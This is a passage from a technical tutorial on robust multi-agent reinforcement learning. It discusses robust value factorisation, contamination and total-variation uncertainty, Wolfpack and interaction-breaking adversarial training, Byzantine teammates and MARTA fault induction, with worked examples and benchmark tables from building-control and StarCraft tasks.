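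( argmax_a₁ Q₁ʳᵒᵇ(h₁, a₁), …, argmax_aₙ Qₙʳᵒᵇ(hₙ, aₙ) ) ∈ argmax_a Q_totʳᵒᵇ(h, a)

The obvious way to get robust utilities is to take each agent's lowest utility over all the models. A small example shows why this fails. The environment follows one of two models, and the team's values are:

| First agent, second agent | Model 1 | Model 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
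| A, B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B, A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B, B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The agents should play the same action, which guarantees 0.7. VDN can represent each model exactly with these utilities:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Agent's own worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, A | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| First agent, B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second agent, A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second agent, B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

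When each agent chooses according to its own worst case, the first plays B and the second plays A, which guarantees only 0.6. The first agent has compared the value of A under model 1 with the value of B under model 2, although the environment can follow only one of these models.

These separate minimums are also arbitrary. Adding 1 to the first agent's utilities under model 1 and subtracting 1 from the second agent's leaves every team value unchanged. But A would then have the better worst case for each agent, and the team would get 0.7.

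### One worst case for the whole team

Qu and colleagues' theorem replaces the separate worst cases with a shared one. The algorithm finds the joint action with the best worst-case value, takes the worst model for that joint action, and gives every agent its utilities under that model. The agents' separate choices then form a best robust joint action.

The proof needs a single model that is worst for every joint action. A rectangular set contains one because the worst probabilities for different joint actions can be combined in the same model. The two models in the example do not form a rectangular set, and the theorem's method fails on them. They are equally bad for A, A, but model 1's utilities lead the agents to B, A, and model 2's lead them to A, B. The paper avoids this problem by taking the first agent's utilities from model 2 and the second agent's from model 1, which is not the theorem's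 method.

A rectangular version of the example would include a model with all four worst-case values: 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. Utilities that satisfy robust IGM exist for it, since both agents can prefer A. But its payoff is non-monotonic, so neither VDN nor QMIX can represent it, even though VDN fits both original models perfectly. If all four joint actions count equally, the best additive fit and the best monotonic fit both lead the agents to choose B, A, as they did when each guarded against its own worst case. Qu and colleagues' guarantee for VDN and QMIX avoids this problem only because it assumes that the values under every model in the set have the required form.

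### Contamination as a smaller discount factor

One of the paper's two uncertainty sets assumes that the nominal model applies with probability 1 − ρ and that anything at all may happen otherwise:

P = (1 − ρ) P⁰ + ρν, for any distribution ν

The worst ν always leads to the joint history with the lowest value, so the update becomes

(𝒯Q)(h, a) = R(s, a) + γ(1 − ρ) E_{h′∼P⁰} [ max_a′ Q(h′, a′) ] + γρ min_h′ max_a′ Q(h′, a′)

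The last term is the adversary's contribution. Qu and colleagues remove it by assuming a fail state, such as one where a robot has fallen over and can't get up, after which every reward is 0. If no other state has a lower value, the minimum is 0, and so is the term.

This leaves the ordinary update with a discount factor of γ(1 − ρ). With γ = 0.99 and 10% contamination, the factor is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. A reward of 20 that arrives ten steps from now then counts as 6.3 instead of 18.1, so the team would choose an immediate reward of 10 over it.

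Any gain from contamination training therefore comes from a smaller discount factor. The designer doesn't have to describe any particular fault, but the agents don't learn to handle particular faults. They act as if the task might end in failure at any step. This could help if rewards become less certain with time, but it is likely to hurt in tasks where agents must first spend many steps gathering information.

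The other set allows a total-variation distance of up to ρ, so the adversary can move at most ρ of the probability from one outcome to another. Suppose the next value is equally likely to be 20 or 10, and ρ = 0.1. The adversary moves 0.1 of the probability from 20 to the fail state, and the expected value falls from 15 to 13. Under contamination, the adversary takes the same share from both outcomes, and the expected value is 13.5. The total-variation version needs an extra network to estimate which outcomes the adversary would take probability from.

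### Results in buildings and StarCraft

In the building task, each agent controls the heating of one zone, and the team is penalised for energy use and uncomfortable temperatures. Qu and colleagues trained teams on data from Tucson and tested them in New York in a different season. A score of 1 means no penalty, and a score of 0 means a penalty of 9,000 per day. GroupDR is an earlier robust method that trains on several climates.

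| Training | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.654 |
| GroupDR | 0.624 | 0.383 | 0.520 |
| Contamination | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.682 |
| Total variation | 0.627 | 0.520 | 0.733 |

Total-variation training reduced the penalty by 33% for VDN, 8% for QMIX and 23% for QTRAN. The standard errors over five runs are mostly between 0.03 and 0.07, so the QMIX gain may be due to chance. Robust VDN did no better than GroupDR. When only the season changed, total-variation training reduced the penalty by 17% to 24%.

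The researchers chose ρ by testing in Tampa and Honolulu, which gave the robust versions some information about other climates. A fairer comparison would also tune the ordinary versions' discount factor in those two cities.

The joint observation reveals the state in this task, but the fail-state assumption doesn't fit. All the rewards are negative, so a state that gave a reward of 0 forever would be the best in the task. With contamination, this should not affect the agents' choices, because the missing term is the same for every joint action and every episode has 288 steps. But it makes the learned values too high. The paper proves that robust values are a lower bound on what is achievable in any environment within the set, and that proof no longer applies to the learned values.

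In StarCraft, three Stalkers fought five Zealots, and the researchers added noise to the enemy positions that agents saw during testing. Contamination training with a small ρ raised the win rates of VDN and QMIX, but a larger ρ lowered their win rates by making the teams too cautious. The theory does not explain the improvement, because the units cannot see the whole battle even if they combine their observations. The noise also changes almost every observation, which puts the test environment outside a set with small ρ.

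### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training disturbs the team while it learns. As the previous section explained, a task in which an attacker with a fixed policy disturbs observations and actions is still a Dec-POMDP, so QMIX or MAPPO can learn from the disturbed episodes without changing its update rule. If the attacker has a limited number of attacks, the state must also include how many are left.

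An attacker that adapts to the team turns the task into a game. Suppose two robots each choose one of two routes, and they score a point if they choose the same route and an attacker has not blocked it. Against an attacker that always blocks the left route, they should always go right. An adaptive attacker would block whichever route they always chose, so any fixed choice would score 0.

The robots now need to be unpredictable, although randomness never raises the best value in a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP. If each robot tosses its own coin, they choose the same route half the time and find it open half of those times, so they average 0.25. If they agree beforehand on a shared list of random choices that the attacker can't see, they average 0.5.

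Many practical methods lie between these two cases. They compute attacks by a fixed rule, but the rule uses value estimates or other networks that change as the team learns. The equivalence with a Dec-POMDP then holds for the attacker as it is at any one moment, but it does not guarantee that training will converge.

### The Wolfpack attack

Earlier attacks usually targeted one agent at a time, so its teammates could learn to help it. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2025) introduces an attack that also targets the helpers.

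1. **First target.** The attack picks one agent at random and replaces its action with the one that gives the lowest Q_tot.
2. **Helpers.** It calculates how the other agents' utilities would change in response to this loss, turns the old and new utilities into action probabilities, and picks the agents whose probabilities change most.
3. **Follow-up.** Over the next few steps, it replaces those agents' actions in the same way.

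To time the attack, a network predicts the next states and observations, and the attacker estimates how far Q_tot would fall if the attack began at each of the next 20 steps. The attacker then decides at random whether to start now, and is more likely to do so when the predicted drop is larger. Suppose the drop is 3 for starting now and 1 for each of the other 19 steps. The probability of starting now is almost 100% at a "temperature" setting of 0.1, 28% at 1, and 6% at 10, close to the 5% of a purely random choice.

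The attack relies on accurate Q_tot values for bad actions, which QMIX can estimate poorly. In 2026, Lee and colleagues observed that such attacks often made units move back and forth when retreating would have hurt the team more.

### Breaking the links between agents

The interaction-breaking method from that 2026 paper does not use Q_tot to choose its attacks. At the start of each training episode, it divides the team at random into two groups. It then tries to reduce the mutual information between them, which it splits into two parts:

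I(o′_G₁, a_G₁ ; a_G₂ | h) = I(o′_G₁ ; a_G₂ | a_G₁, h) + I(a_G₁ ; a_G₂ | h)

G₁ is the smaller group, G₂ is the rest of the team, and o′ is the next observation. The first part measures how much one group's actions affect what the other sees. The attack reduces it by setting the most informative entries of each agent's observation to zero, which in StarCraft mostly hides the other group. The second part measures how closely the groups' actions are linked. The attack reduces this part by sometimes making agents in the smaller group take the action that reveals least about what the other group will do.

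In a team whose agents act separately, the second part is exactly zero, because the joint history h already accounts for everything that links their actions. The attack must therefore be responding to errors in the network that estimates this part. The attack still does damage, mainly by making units retreat.

The method makes training harder as the team improves, raising the maximum probability of an action attack by a tenth whenever the average win rate is at least 80%.

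Lee and colleagues compared QMIX teams trained against different attacks. The table shows the percentage of games won, averaged over six StarCraft battles. The varied action attacks come from a 2023 method that evolves a diverse set of attackers.

| Trained against | No disturbance | Random noise | Observation attack | Varied action attacks | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking | One unit disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
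| Nothing | 97 | 72 | 74 | 68 | 40 | 6 | 25 |
| Observation attack | 97 | 84 | 97 | 71 | 61 | 9 | 33 |
| Varied action attacks | 98 | 83 | 84 | 89 | 64 | 14 | 40 |
| Wolfpack | 98 | 85 | 89 | 92 | 92 | 14 | 38 |
| Interaction-breaking | 99 | 89 | 93 | 93 | 86 | 86 | 80 |

None of these methods lowered the win rate without disturbances. Much of the interaction-breaking method's large lead over Wolfpack training comes from its results against the attack it trained on. Across the other four kinds of disturbance, from random noise to Wolfpack, it wins 90% of games on average, compared with 89% for Wolfpack training.

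The test with a disabled unit is better evidence, since no method trained on exactly that fault. The fault still resembles the interaction-breaking attack, which can control one agent throughout an episode in the three smallest battles. In the battle between teams of eight Marines, where the attack spreads over more agents, the method won 87% of games with a disabled unit, compared with 25% for Wolfpack training. The surviving Marines learned to move a healthy unit to the front while injured ones fell back.

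Training did not make up for every disadvantage. When three Marines started with 20% less health, no method won more than 6% of its games against three opposing Marines.

The method also helped in three SMACv2 battles, where it won 52% to 78% of undisturbed games, compared with 45% to 61% for ordinary QMIX. Under the method's own attack, it won 33% to 50%, compared with 5% to 11% for QMIX. The method doesn't need value factorisation, so it also works with MAPPO. In the battle with eight Marines on each side, it raised MAPPO's win rate under the interaction-breaking attack from 5% to 95%, with almost no change in undisturbed games.

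### Teammates that fail or turn hostile

A team that always prepares for a hostile member may give up useful cooperation with members that work normally. Li, Guo and colleagues, in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023), address this by giving each agent a hidden type, cooperative or adversarial. Its teammates form beliefs about that type from what they observe, and act on those beliefs. "Byzantine" is a computing term for components that may behave in any way.

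The earlier table with payoffs of 8, −12 and 0 shows how this can help. Suppose the agents play repeatedly and see each other's actions. A partner has a 10% chance of being stuck on B, while a working partner plays A 95% of the time and B otherwise. At first, the partner plays A with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the average payoff is 5.1 for playing A and −10.3 for playing B.

If the partner then plays B once, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is stuck to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 0.69. Playing A is now worth −6.1 and playing B −3.5, so the agent should switch to B. An agent that prepared only for a stuck partner would have played B from the start and lost the benefit of cooperating.

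This example is still a Dec-POMDP, because the partner's condition can be part of the state. It becomes a game if a hostile partner chooses its actions strategically, for instance by cooperating until the team trusts it. In either case, the agents need observations that help them tell the types of partner apart. In Dec-Tiger, an agent would learn little from the sounds alone about whether its partner has failed.

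### Faults with a price or a budget

*Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) focuses on agents that malfunction without strategic intent. Its method, MARTA, first appeared in 2025. During training, a "switcher" decides at each step whether one agent should fail, and which one. An adversary then chooses the faulty agent's action, either at random or to do as much harm as possible.

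The switcher incurs a penalty c for each fault, so a fault is worthwhile only if it lowers the team's expected reward by more than c. With c = 5, the switcher would not trigger a car failure that loses the team 3 on an open road, but would trigger one that loses 12 at a junction. In a traffic task, the trained switcher concentrated faults at junctions, entrances and exits. If c is close to zero, faults can occur everywhere and the team becomes overcautious. A second version replaces the penalty with a fixed budget of faults and adds the number remaining to the state.

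Mguni and colleagues prove that the game between team and switcher has a unique value and that a form of Q-learning converges to it. The proof uses values of the full state, and the Q-learning update lets the healthy agents choose their best joint response once the fault is known. But agents that act on separate histories may not know which agent has failed. The route example shows that a game with separate histories need not have a single value. An attacker that commits first to blocking each route half the time limits the team to 0.5, but a team that commits first to separate coin tosses can guarantee only 0.25.

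The table shows average returns with faults during testing.

| Task | QMIX | QMIX with MARTA | VDN | VDN with MARTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic junction | −54.2 | −48.2 | −40.1 | −24.9 |
| Foraging | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Chasing a target | 395 | 480 | 347 | 420 |
| 3 Marines against 3 | 1.14 | 2.45 | 2.57 | 5.57 |
| 8 Marines against 8 | 4.18 | 4.57 | 5.08 | 5.58 |
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots against the same | 4.87 | 6.08 | 6.05 | 7.31 |

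MARTA improved every average, but each average comes from only three runs. The largest gain, 117% for VDN with three Marines, starts from a baseline of 2.57 with a standard deviation of 3.14. The fault rates also differ between the QMIX and VDN columns in most tasks, so comparing them does not show which base method copes better.

MARTA performed about as well as the Bayesian-game method when the same agent could fail in training and testing, but did better when any agent could fail at any step during testing. Learning when to trigger faults worked much better than triggering them at random.

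### Choosing what to train against

| Approach | What the designer must specify | Effect on undisturbed performance | Evidence of wider benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust value factorisation | How far the real environment may differ from the simulator | Sometimes improves it, but a large ρ makes teams overcautious | New climates and seasons, noisy observations |
| Wolfpack training | Number of attacks, their length and number of helpers attacked | No loss in StarCraft | Other attacks on observations and actions, but not broken interactions |
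| Interaction-breaking training | Size of the smaller group and how much to hide | No loss in StarCraft, gains in SMACv2 | Other attacks and disabled units |
| Bayesian types | Possible types and how likely each is | Depends on how often agents wrongly suspect a partner | Weaker than MARTA when faults move between agents |
| MARTA | Price or number of faults, and how a faulty agent behaves | Little evidence, as most tests included faults | Faults that move between agents |

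Robustness to one disturbance is weak evidence of robustness to another, so a designer who knows which faults are likely should train on those first. Random versions of these faults are an easy place to start. In the StarCraft tests, training with random actions alone raised the average win rate under the Wolfpack attack from 40% to 60%.

If the designer is mainly worried that the simulator is slightly wrong, they can start by lowering the discount factor and varying the simulator's settings during training. Total-variation training requires an extra network, so it is worth using only if it does better than both of these methods. Learned or planned attacks are more useful when several agents may fail together or when someone may deliberately interfere.

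Before starting robust training, the designer should compute the usual and cautious policies for a small version of the task, as in the Dec-Tiger table. If the cautious policy gains 0.37 in the worst case but loses 5.47 in normal use, a better sensor may help more than robust training.
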